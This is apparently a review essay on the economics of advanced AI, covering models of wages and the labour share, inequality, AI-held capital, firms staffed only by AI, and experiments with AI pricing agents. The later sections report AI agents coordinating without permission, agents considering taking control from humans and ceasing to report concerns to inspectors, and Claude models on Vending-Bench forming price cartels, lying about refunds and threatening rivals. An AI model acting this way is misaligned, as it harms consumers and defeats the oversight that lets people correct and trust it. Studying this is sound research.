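At first, automation raises wages because the economy produces more and workers concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. But each newly automated task also pushes workers into the tasks that remain. Eventually there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they can do, and some people have to go back to work that a machine could do. Competition then holds everyone's wage to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

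In the simulations, machines start with 4.6 units of capacity for every unit that workers provide, or about 82 percent of the total, and about 61 percent of tasks are already automated. If nobody built more machines, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 percent of tasks, and the wage would then be a little over a third of its starting level. Investment delays this because more machines make workers scarcer again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

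Wages collapse in three of the four main scenarios and begin to recover in only one of those. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, while the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the third scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of harder tasks, and wages collapse but begin to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up. In the fourth, automation continues at roughly its historical pace and wages rise indefinitely.

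Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. When production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as a mineral, wages peak after about ten years even at the historical pace of automation. When AI also speeds up research, technology improves so fast that wages start to rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but don't combine them in one model, so their paper does not settle what happens to wages after full automation.

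### A ceiling on pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a gentler conclusion from similar premises. The model distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, which doesn't. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it, and some supplementary work stays entirely human. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output in the long run is

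Y = A × (Q + human labour measured in compute)

where Q is the economy's computing power, or compute, and A is what a unit of it produces. Before AGI, people and computers multiply each other's output. Afterwards, their contributions simply add up.

A worker's pay therefore cannot exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If renting enough compute to do an hour of accountancy costs 30 dollars, no firm will pay an accountant more than 30 dollars an hour. The wage stays above zero because the compute has other valuable uses. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power increases.

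How soon this happens depends on how much computing it takes to do a person's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing capacity of all the computers. But this comparison assumes that replicating someone's work takes as much computing as running their brain. Some tasks take far less, such as arithmetic on a pocket calculator, and the less computing the work takes, the lower the ceiling on pay.

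Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers could earn more by leaving to produce things in the old way, they would already be doing so in a competitive economy.

Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two papers use different baselines. Restrepo's is an economy with no compute and no other capital, while Korinek and Suh start with workers who already benefit from a large stock of machines. In their model, wages collapse to exactly what people would earn with no machines at all, so Restrepo's result still holds, but it doesn't guarantee anyone today's wage. The proof also fails if the group that leaves needs farmland for which the AI economy can pay more. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, which helps people who own land.

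### Reasons labour might stay scarce

The simplest objection is that some essential task may always need a person. A hospital that automates everything except surgery still needs surgeons, and as the rest of its work becomes cheap, a growing part of its budget goes to them. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Trammell and Patel accept it, and say the labour share could even rise if labour remained a bottleneck for some important goods. But they argue that full automation will come sooner or later, because rising wages would make it increasingly profitable to build a machine for the remaining work.

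That reply assumes that such a machine is possible at some price. If so, high pay for the last human jobs gives firms an incentive to automate them. Otherwise, the bottleneck is permanent and most of the pessimistic results no longer hold. Korinek and Suh add that even an endless supply of hard tasks protects wages only if enough of them remain at each stage of automation.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a falling labour share is far from a labour share of zero. For labour to become negligible, Albrecht argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must keep growing without limit. Limitless growth requires the return on new machines to always exceed depreciation plus the reward investors want for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date quickly, so depreciation could be 30 percent a year, and with 3 percent for waiting,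 the required return would be 33 percent. If the return falls below this, investment only replaces what wears out, and the capital share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

Suppose the elasticity is 2, capital is initially worth three years of output, and investors need a return of 8 percent to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. Returns start at 11 percent and fall as capital accumulates. They reach 8 percent when the capital stock has roughly tripled, so the tenfold increase never happens, and the labour share stops falling at about 54 percent. Even with an elasticity above one, therefore, the labour share becomes negligible only if machines also become better or cheaper.

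Albrecht's argument has weaknesses too. Hardware becomes obsolete because next year's chips do more for the same money, so an investor who loses 30 percent on old hardware can replace it with something better. The return an investor needs and the amount of computing each dollar buys therefore rise together. Albrecht also says perfect substitution makes labour worthless, but in both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's, workers who compete directly with machines still earn a positive wage. Their share of income vanishes only because the machines multiply.

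People may also keep paying for things because other people make them. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, points to the decline of farm work as evidence that people find new valuable things to do when machines take over. Korinek and Suh model something similar as "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society may reserve for humans. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

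Trammell and Patel answer that their argument holds even if human singers and athletes remain, as long as consumers find the machine-made version a good enough substitute that they don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine-made one becomes plentiful. Restrepo goes further and doubts that parents would insist on human care if an AI system could treat their sick child better. Neither reply settles the matter, because nobody knows how people would spend ten or a hundred times their present income. Handmade goods and live performance could become what rich people mostly buy. But this would protect most workers only if the rich were human, because an AI system that owned a mine would have no obvious reason to spend the profits on such things.

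### Inequality among human owners

If labour's share of income falls to almost nothing, people's incomes will depend on what they own. Trammell and Patel assume that humans continue to own the capital and examine how ownership is divided among them. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for US income and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same rate of return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now.

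They expect worse because people with little wealth own assets such as a modest house in Kansas City, which contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy, while the rich own most of the shares in AI companies. They suggest that the Gini for income could settle around 0.95 as a result. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Even that level is stable only if everyone saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that returns would be equal because everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice. Today's relative wealth would then stay fixed. Trammell and Patel think the gaps would widen. The rich tend to save more, and they can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers. If one family earns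 10 percent a year and another earns 8 percent, and both reinvest everything, the first family's fortune grows two and a half times as much over 50 years.

Founders of new companies could once overtake the heirs to large fortunes. They no longer can when AI systems are the entrepreneurs, because the profits of new companies then go to whoever owns those systems. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. This no longer works when the equipment doesn't need labour.

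On this account, operators and other large owners of capital control the economy. Most people could still be better off than they are today, depending on wages and how much of the income governments redistribute. But a family that spent its capital could never earn it back.

### Capital that belongs to AI

Growiec and colleagues drop the assumption that humans own everything. In what they call a dual economy, AI systems keep the income they earn and invest it. This could begin when managers give an AI system authority over its earnings because doing so makes the company more competitive. The system might also hold assets through legal personhood, through human front men, or illegally. As long as AI systems respect human property, the human and AI economies accumulate capital side by side, and the human economy becomes a shrinking share of the total.

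According to the paper, capital owned by AI has the same effect on household income as capital owned by foreigners. Suppose the machines in a country earn 60 a year. If residents own all of them, residents receive 60. If outsiders own half, residents receive 30, whether the other 30 goes to a fund in Singapore or to an AI system that buys more computers with it. National output can therefore grow rapidly while residents receive little of the gain.

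The equivalence holds for little besides income. Foreign shareholders eventually want to consume something and have governments that sign treaties, whereas an AI owner might want nothing that people sell and answer to no government. Growiec and colleagues also expect that the two economies could conflict over land, energy and minerals, after which the AI systems might stop respecting human property altogether.

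A hypothetical example shows how AI-held capital could overtake human-held capital. Suppose AI systems hold 1 percent of all capital and theirs grows by 10 percent a year, while human-held capital grows by 3 percent. The ratio of AI-held to human-held capital starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.10/1.03 each year, so AI systems hold more than half of all capital after about 70 years. If their capital grows by 30 percent a year, it takes about 20. People are richer by then in both cases, with nearly eight times their original capital after 70 years and 1.8 times after 20.

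The AI systems' share of capital could grow even if they were no better at investing than people. If both earned 10 percent but people spent seven points of it on food, housing and everything else they enjoy, people's capital would grow more slowly. For the same reason, Trammell and Patel expect the most patient savers to eventually own almost everything. If both kinds of capital grew at the same rate, the AI share would stay at 1 percent.

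Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, modelled foreign ownership in more detail. The simulated country, based on the United Kingdom, imports its AI and pays the foreign owners a licence fee worth about an eighth of output. The foreign owners use their income to buy shares in domestic capital and end up with about 70 percent of it, or almost all of it if the fee rises as automation spreads. Wossnig presents these figures as conditional on the model's assumptions. Ownership shifts through ordinary, voluntary sales. No machine owns anything in the simulation, but the accounting would be the same if one did.

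### Whether ownership keeps people in control

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) disputes the common reply that humans own the capital today, so they can live off it as a kind of aristocracy while machines do the work. Millidge takes the comparison literally and explains why owning the old capital didn't save the aristocrats in Duvenaud's example of the Industrial Revolution.

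The valuable forms of capital changed from farmland to factories, mines and railways. Landowners could in principle have sold their estates and bought a share of all the new capital, but most growth came from young firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in. Many of those firms started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits. Investors today have a similar problem, since index funds don't include most start-ups.

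Investors also fail to capture all the value that their money creates. To do so, they would have to know exactly how much each borrower could afford to pay. Medieval landlords came close because they could predict a field's yield and set the rent accordingly. Nobody could predict the profits of a cotton mill, so the mill owner kept much of them. Millidge argues that AI agents would similarly keep part of what they earn and reinvest it.

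If existing owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each economic "generation", they hold only half of the total after 69 generations. If they lose half each time, which Millidge considers closer to historical experience, they hold 3 percent after five. Faster economic growth makes each generation shorter.

Millidge's last reason is that shareholders already have limited power over the managers they delegate to, who know the business better and care more about it. If those managers were AIs that think faster than any shareholder, legal ownership could come to mean as little as it does in Christiano's account.

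The value that leaked from landowners went to other people, however, so the historical comparison shows only that one group of humans can lose its position to another. Value would leave human hands altogether only if AI systems could keep money of their own. Millidge acknowledges that there is little direct economic incentive to build such independent agents, and thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, malicious people or a slow increase in autonomy. The leak argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that today's owners will keep their position, but much weaker reason to expect that AI will replace them.

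Millidge expects this disempowerment to be relative and thinks human political power might outlast human economic power. One reader replying to Millidge's essay on LessWrong accepted nearly all of its reasoning but denied that a peaceful loss of power is necessarily bad.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI makes existing powers more effective and more entrenched. This is compatible with much of Millidge's account, because capital can become more important even if its owners change.

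### What the models leave out

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks most economic models of this future are misleading because they change a few numbers and keep the basic structure of today's economy. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, gives property rights as an example. A property right is often a row in a database that a state or company maintains, and it has force because the state will act on it. A model that assumes secure property therefore also assumes a functioning government that protects people. Thompson objects to Trammell and Patel on related grounds, finding it contradictory that AI would dominate everything while property law stayed as it is.

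Standard models also assume that only humans consume. If AI systems own capital and have goals, their spending counts as demand, and an economy could serve them efficiently. Human wants may not be stable either. Kulveit compares people among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old among adults, who can change what the child wants just by pointing things out.

Kulveit is also unconvinced by the argument from comparative advantage, which holds that people will always have work because even a superior AI has to choose how to spend its time. An AI system that can start another copy of itself doesn't face that choice in the usual way. Its limit is the cost of another copy, and if that cost is low enough, human pay falls to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage even though the theory remains true. Restrepo's ceiling on pay also implies very low wages if the compute needed to replace a person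 becomes very cheap.

An economist who replied to Kulveit's essay largely agreed, and blamed academic publishing, where reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and more readily accept small changes to established models. But the criticism applies less to the dual economy model, in which AI systems own capital and make decisions apart from human preferences. The paper also states openly that the model depends on respect for human property. Kulveit also calculates that an analysis that ignores ten considerations, each with a 60 percent chance of turning out as the analysis requires, holds in only 0.6 percent of possible worlds. This is correct only if the ten are independent and any one of them could overturn the result. If most depend on whether governments keep control of AI, the chance that the analysis holds could be close to 60 percent.

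In discussing government, Trammell and Patel accept that people could lose the power that comes from being needed for production, but suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, which AI could spread more widely. In a comment below their essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that an engineered virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would treat a large free population as a danger. This is a serious problem with relying on threats, but it doesn't show that voting and law would fail too.

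### Conclusions that follow from assumptions alone

Nearly every result in these papers is a deduction, so anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the conclusion, and no observation of today's economy could confirm or refute the deduction itself. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stays above one and capital keeps growing relative to labour, the labour share falls. If machines can do all essential work and computing power grows without limit, the labour share goes to zero and pay has a ceiling. If AI-held capital always grows faster than human-held capital by some fixed margin, AI systems eventually hold almost all capital.

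Other conclusions, such as the collapse after three years, the foreign share of 70 percent and the Gini of 0.95, depend on the particular inputs, several of which were chosen because they were convenient or conventional. Total wages after AGI could be above or below today's, depending on how much existing machinery adds to pay and whether people have to compete with AI for land and energy.

The models cannot establish whether AI will be able to do every essential task, which determines what happens to labour. They also cannot establish whether AI systems will ever own property or whether AI managers will still carry out orders from shareholders and governments, two questions that determine who would be in control.

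## Models of companies staffed entirely by AI

Models of the labour share treat the economy as one pool of workers and machines, but people work for firms and keep their jobs only while those firms survive competition. A recent economic model describes when AI-only firms, in which AI agents do all the work and management, would outcompete firms that employ people. The model is mainly about AI replacing workers, but in such firms AI would also make all the management decisions.

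### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. A company that buys a brochure from outside has to find a printer, compare prices and agree a contract. It can avoid this by employing its own printer, but then someone has to supervise the printer and coordinate the work with everyone else's. A firm therefore stops growing when doing one more job itself costs as much as buying it from outside.

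Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give three reasons why human firms become harder to run as they grow. People have limited attention and memory. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so details are lost when work passes from one person to another. They also have careers and aims of their own. Copies of one AI model might avoid all three limits, because they are identical, can hand over all their working material instead of a summary, and can pursue a single objective. Imas, Koh and Legg are economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems.

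### An economy of fourteen people

The model separates competence, which is how good agents are at their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. Its main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Every firm needs both skills, and its weaker skill limits its competence. A coder working alone therefore has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. The coordinators score 1 at both tasks, but their coordination is 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the specialists.

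In a firm with m members and average coordination c,

output per member = competence × e^(1.75 × m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the drag from having more colleagues to keep up with, which goes on increasing as long as c is below 1. Output per member is highest at

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

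| Coordination | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best firm size | 6 | 11 | 34 | 174 | No limit |

Competence does not appear in the second formula. Workers who are twice as skilled produce twice as much in a firm of any size, so greater skill gives the firm no reason to grow. When coordination is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member than a smaller one, so a single firm can undercut all the others if the market is large enough.

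Firms can run any number of copies of the AI, and wages are measured in units of the cost of running one copy. Someone who works for no firm gets 0.25 units.

| AI in the example | AI competence | AI coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Average-level | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Highly skilled | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
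| Highly coordinated | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Both | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

In the model, average-level AI matches the average person working alone. It lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90, because AI-only firms add to supply and push down the price of what everyone produces. Everyone still keeps their job, because a human team can combine a coder's strength with a writer's, whereas copies of the same AI all have the same weaknesses. Imas and colleagues call this human advantage "mosaic intelligence".

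The effect on living standards depends on what people buy. The price of the firms' output falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so a specialist's wage buys about 14 units of it before and after. When the AI is highly skilled, the wage still buys about 14 units, but a specialist who could once have paid for four copies of the AI can pay for less than half of one, and anything that hasn't become cheaper, such as land, is also harder to afford. This is relative disempowerment for someone who mostly buys what AI produces, but it could be absolute for someone who spends most of their pay on rent.

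### Gradual and sudden job loss

Imas and colleagues study how people lose their jobs by raising the income available outside these firms from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. They then improve the AI in two ways.

On the first path, the AI coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators and becomes better at coding and writing. A firm that mixes people and AI gradually replaces its specialists, employing 4.58 of them when AI competence is 3 (the model allows fractions of a person), 2.39 at 3.15, and none at about 3.3. By the time this path starts, AI has driven human-only firms out of this market, and the other seven or so specialists have lost their jobs.

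On the second path, AI competence stays at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms and all twelve lose their jobs at once. The human teams are still more competent, at 5 to the AI's 4, and the AI is well short of the level at which one giant firm could take over the market. The AI-only firms win because they work best with about eleven members, compared with six for the human firms.

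The outcome depends on whether people and AI produce more together or apart. If they produce more together, firms employ both and adjust the mix as AI improves. If they produce more apart, all-human firms compete on cost with all-AI firms, and a tiny advantage can decide which kind survives. Better AI coordination can move an economy from mixed firms to separate ones, so unemployment could rise slowly for a while and then jump.

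This makes it less clear that gradual disempowerment would be gradual. Davidson's hope that people would have time to respond assumes that they could see the change coming. On the second path, employment figures would look normal until the break. Specialists' pay would give some warning by falling from 1.14 to 1 beforehand, but people might not recognise such a modest fall as the start of a collapse. The change would still come from customers choosing the cheaper firm, not from a sudden takeover.

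"Sudden" here also means over a small improvement in AI. The model doesn't specify how long that improvement would take, and it could be a week or several years. Different industries would probably reach their breaking points at different times, so a series of abrupt collapses could look like a steady decline in national statistics.

Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios, not forecasts. They admit that the formula for output is somewhat ad hoc, and they checked the two paths by computer at selected points without proving that the results hold everywhere. They also don't study what happens to jobs if AI improves beyond the last row of the table, so the twelve specialists who still have work there offer little reassurance about the longer term. The model has only one type of AI, and its price stays the same however many copies firms run.

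### How well AI teams work together now

The numbers in the example are invented, but researchers can measure how the output of real AI teams grows with their size. In the model, a large firm's output grows roughly in proportion to m^c, and unlimited growth begins only when c is above 1. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that put c between 0.48 and 0.68 for current AI teams. At those values, ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much.

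Such weak coordination rules out a giant firm, but small AI-only firms could still outcompete human firms if the AI is competent enough. With an AI coordination of 0.68, the example's formulas imply that AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms once AI competence reaches about 5.7, compared with the 9 that human specialists score at their best task.

How well teams of AI agents perform depends heavily on the type of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same total amount of text to reason in. A team with a central coordinator did 80.9 percent better than a single agent on work that could be done in parallel, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse on tasks in which each step depended on the last. Agents that worked without checking each other amplified errors 17.2 times, and a central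 coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. Imas and colleagues also cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which AI teams failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. This is weaker evidence about coordination, because a single agent may fail on many of the same tasks.

A direct test found evidence against the idea that identical copies can pass on their work without loss. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the information in easy puzzles between two copies of the same model and compared the pair with one copy that saw everything, using 32 tasks and 11 models. The weakest models succeeded about half as often in pairs. The copies invented facts, didn't ask for information they were missing, and accepted each other's answers without checking. More capable models lost less, and simple instructions to avoid these mistakes recovered much of the loss. The newest models in the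 test, such as GPT-5, are no longer the most capable, so the loss may be smaller today.

Adding members to a group often helps little when they all work on the same question. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares AI agents that debate an answer with people pulling on a rope, who each pull less hard as the group grows. According to its fitted curves, eight people pull about three times as hard as one, but eight debating agents are equivalent to only about 1.3 agents on hard arithmetic problems. This is weak evidence about firms that divide up their work, since agents in a debate all do the same job.

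Communication also becomes a burden as teams grow. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams made up of copies of one model. As the teams got larger, their performance rose and then fell, while the amount of text they used increased with the square of their size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes handling this as human companies do, by giving agents fixed roles, limiting who talks to whom, and having a coordinator combine the results.

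Training can teach AI agents to organise themselves as a company. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to act as a small company, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. During training, the chief executives began to hire more lead engineers, and the teams reviewed each other's work more often. Coordination took up 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight, a slower rise than if every agent had communicated with every other. Lines of code grew with the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. On tasks that allowed many different approaches, the exponent was 0.66. However, lines of code are a poor measure of useful output, and leaving the chief executive out of the count of specialists may make the growth look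 slower than it was.

The clearest benefit of these teams was speed. They took roughly a third as long as a single agent that produced the same amount of text, and scored about as well. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on building software, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in scores was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

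Much larger teams have succeeded in mathematics. In September 2026 dozens of Anthropic's agents completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running a newer model then reproduced the proof, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. These results show that very large AI teams can work, but not that each added agent contributes as much as the one before. OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent. Formal proofs also suit large teams unusually well, because a computer can check each piece and reject mistakes before they spread, while few companies can check their products so easily.

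Working without a boss or a fixed structure remains harder for AI agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as equals over a long period. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), where agents had to gather resources and build things together, AI teams earned only about 6 percent of the available score at every level of difficulty, and larger models were not reliably better. Copies of the same model have some advantage in predicting each other's choices. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) gave agents conflicting goals, and copies of five of the seven models agreed on who should give way on the first attempt in over 90 percent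 of cases. Copies of the other two agreed in only 61 and 71 percent.

AI teams could also mix different models instead of using copies of one. *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, from NTT Research, describes an experiment in which groups of eight agents did best when they combined two different models. If this holds more widely, AI-only firms could also combine different strengths, and people would lose part of the advantage that protects their jobs in the example.

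For now, large AI teams gain more in speed than in output per agent. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that the measured exponents leave out the value of speed. A firm that delivers in a day what its rivals deliver in a month may win their customers even if its agents waste much of their effort.

### Who would control an AI-only firm

If coordination did rise above 1, the operator of the model's giant firm would be in control, not AI systems as a group. The copies in the model own nothing and have no aims of their own. The firm pays for them and decides what they make. The operator would also be freer than the owners in Critch's production web. It could order its agents to stop and still have a business afterwards, because there would be no rival of similar size to take the firm's customers.

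This operator appears harmless in the model because a newcomer is assumed to be able to offer to serve the whole market more cheaply at any time. The operator therefore only breaks even, and its customers receive the gains from its size. In practice, a company that owned the best AI could refuse to rent it to competitors and then raise its prices. However, Imas and colleagues expect that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from absorbing a whole market.

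An operator also needs its agents to do what it wants. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider an economy in which AI agents carry out long and complex tasks with little human oversight. They point out that machine learning leaves the agents' goals opaque. This weakens a supposed advantage of staffing a firm with copies of one model, since every copy would share any hidden flaw. Good coordination could then help the agents act against their operator. During a security test in July 2026, AI agents that were meant to work separately coordinated without permission.

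Zarov and colleagues looked for this danger in their trained teams. In one test, agents could take control from a committee of humans. None of the 2,400 agents did so, although most considered it. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but later this happened in no more than 7 percent of runs. Reporting also collapsed in a test involving a cyberattack, while in a third test, about an unsafe product, it fell and then recovered. The operator of such a firm would have agents that refuse to do harm themselves but often don't report problems.

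Coase's argument can also imply smaller firms. Shahidi and colleagues (2025), whom Imas and colleagues cite, ask whether AI agents could remove most of the cost of finding suppliers and agreeing contracts. If they did, firms would have less reason to do work themselves and might shrink. Better communication between agents could therefore produce one enormous company or many tiny ones, depending on whether it reduces costs more within firms or between them. An economy of tiny AI-only firms would be closer to the production web, in which no one is in control, unless the firms' agents learned to act together, for instance by fixing prices.

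## Experiments in which AI agents price, trade and bargain

Researchers can test directly whether AI agents fix prices by putting several in a simulated market and recording what they charge. These experiments mainly concern delegation, because the agents decide what to charge and what to buy. They are also relevant to the transfer of ownership, because a successful cartel moves money from customers to its agents' operators. They provide no evidence about lock-in, because an experimenter can end a simulation at any time.

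### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Two shops that sell similar goods both do well if both charge a high price, but each can do better for a while by undercutting the other. If both undercut, prices fall to the competitive level. Sellers who collude keep prices above that level, and they can do so without a secret meeting. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for high prices that come from learning algorithms or AI that no human designed to collude.

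The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), before language models were good enough for such work. Their programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program kept a table of how profitable every price had been after each pair of prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the best record and sometimes tried another at random. The programs could not send each other messages and started with no knowledge of the market.

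Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards what a monopoly would earn:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the main experiment, two competing programs reached 85 percent on average. Three reached 64 percent and four reached 56 percent, so collusion became harder with more competitors but did not disappear.

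High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then returned to the old level over several more rounds. Economists look for this pattern of reward and punishment because it makes undercutting unprofitable. If each seller in the simulated market earns 100 per round at the monopoly price, a seller that undercuts in the most profitable way earns about 122 for one round. If a price war then brings both sellers down to the competitive level, each earns about 66. One round of price war therefore costs the seller that undercut about 34, which is more than the roughly 22 it gained.

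The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than any shop could afford to run at real prices. Some economists doubt that punishment explains most of the high prices in such experiments. *Collusion by mistake*, a critique that *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites, argues that programs can get stuck at high prices because they don't experiment enough. If so, better programs would compete harder and customers would gain, but if the programs do learn to punish, better ones might keep prices high more reliably.

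### Language models collude faster

Language models are trained on text that covers price wars, so they don't need a long period of trial and error to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on such models compete with one another. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. In early versions of the experiment, GPT-4 agents received the history of prices and sales and wrote notes for the next round.

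Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Every agent had instructions to pursue profit, but some also had a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Those agents charged less than the others, though still more than the competitive price. Fish and colleagues also found that worry about price wars contributed to the high prices. An agent may therefore keep its price high because it expects retaliation, whether or not its rival would retaliate. The results extended to auctions, where collusion among bidders lowers the price the seller receives.

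Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up the customers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models chose how much of each of several products to make, and the market set the prices. The agents divided the market, which leaves customers with one main seller for each product even if the firms have not agreed on a price.

Newer models collude more openly when they have the chance. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pricing game in which three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost of 10, tried to maximise their own profits. With a private channel for messages, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that a price war would only cut everyone's margin. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.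 Matching prices would suggest collusion only if they stayed well above 10, because fierce competition would also lead identical sellers to charge the same price, close to that cost.

*On the fragility of AI agent collusion* found that collusion weakens when the agents differ in patience or in the data they can see, and when more of them compete. Real markets usually contain such differences, but many experiments use two or three copies of one model with identical costs, which is close to ideal for a cartel. These experiments are therefore better evidence that agents can collude than that they usually would. But real markets would look more like the experiments if a few models came to set prices for most shops.

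### The Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave over long periods, runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which one model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to operate for a year. The model finds suppliers by searching the internet, haggles by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. If the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Otherwise, its score is the money in its bank account at the end of the year.

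The Arena is a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score.

Successive Claude models from Anthropic fixed prices on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in February 2026. According to the website Claude World, it recruited all three competitors and set prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had all created cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 engaged only in price fixing, and did so less often. It raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 percent after one agreement and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly".

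Opus 4.8 also enforced its agreements. It warned a rival that it and a partner had larger reserves and would outlast the rival in a price war, then asked the rival to restore the agreed prices. The Q-learning programs found the same mechanism by trial and error, but Opus 4.8 could threaten punishment in advance and might never have to carry it out.

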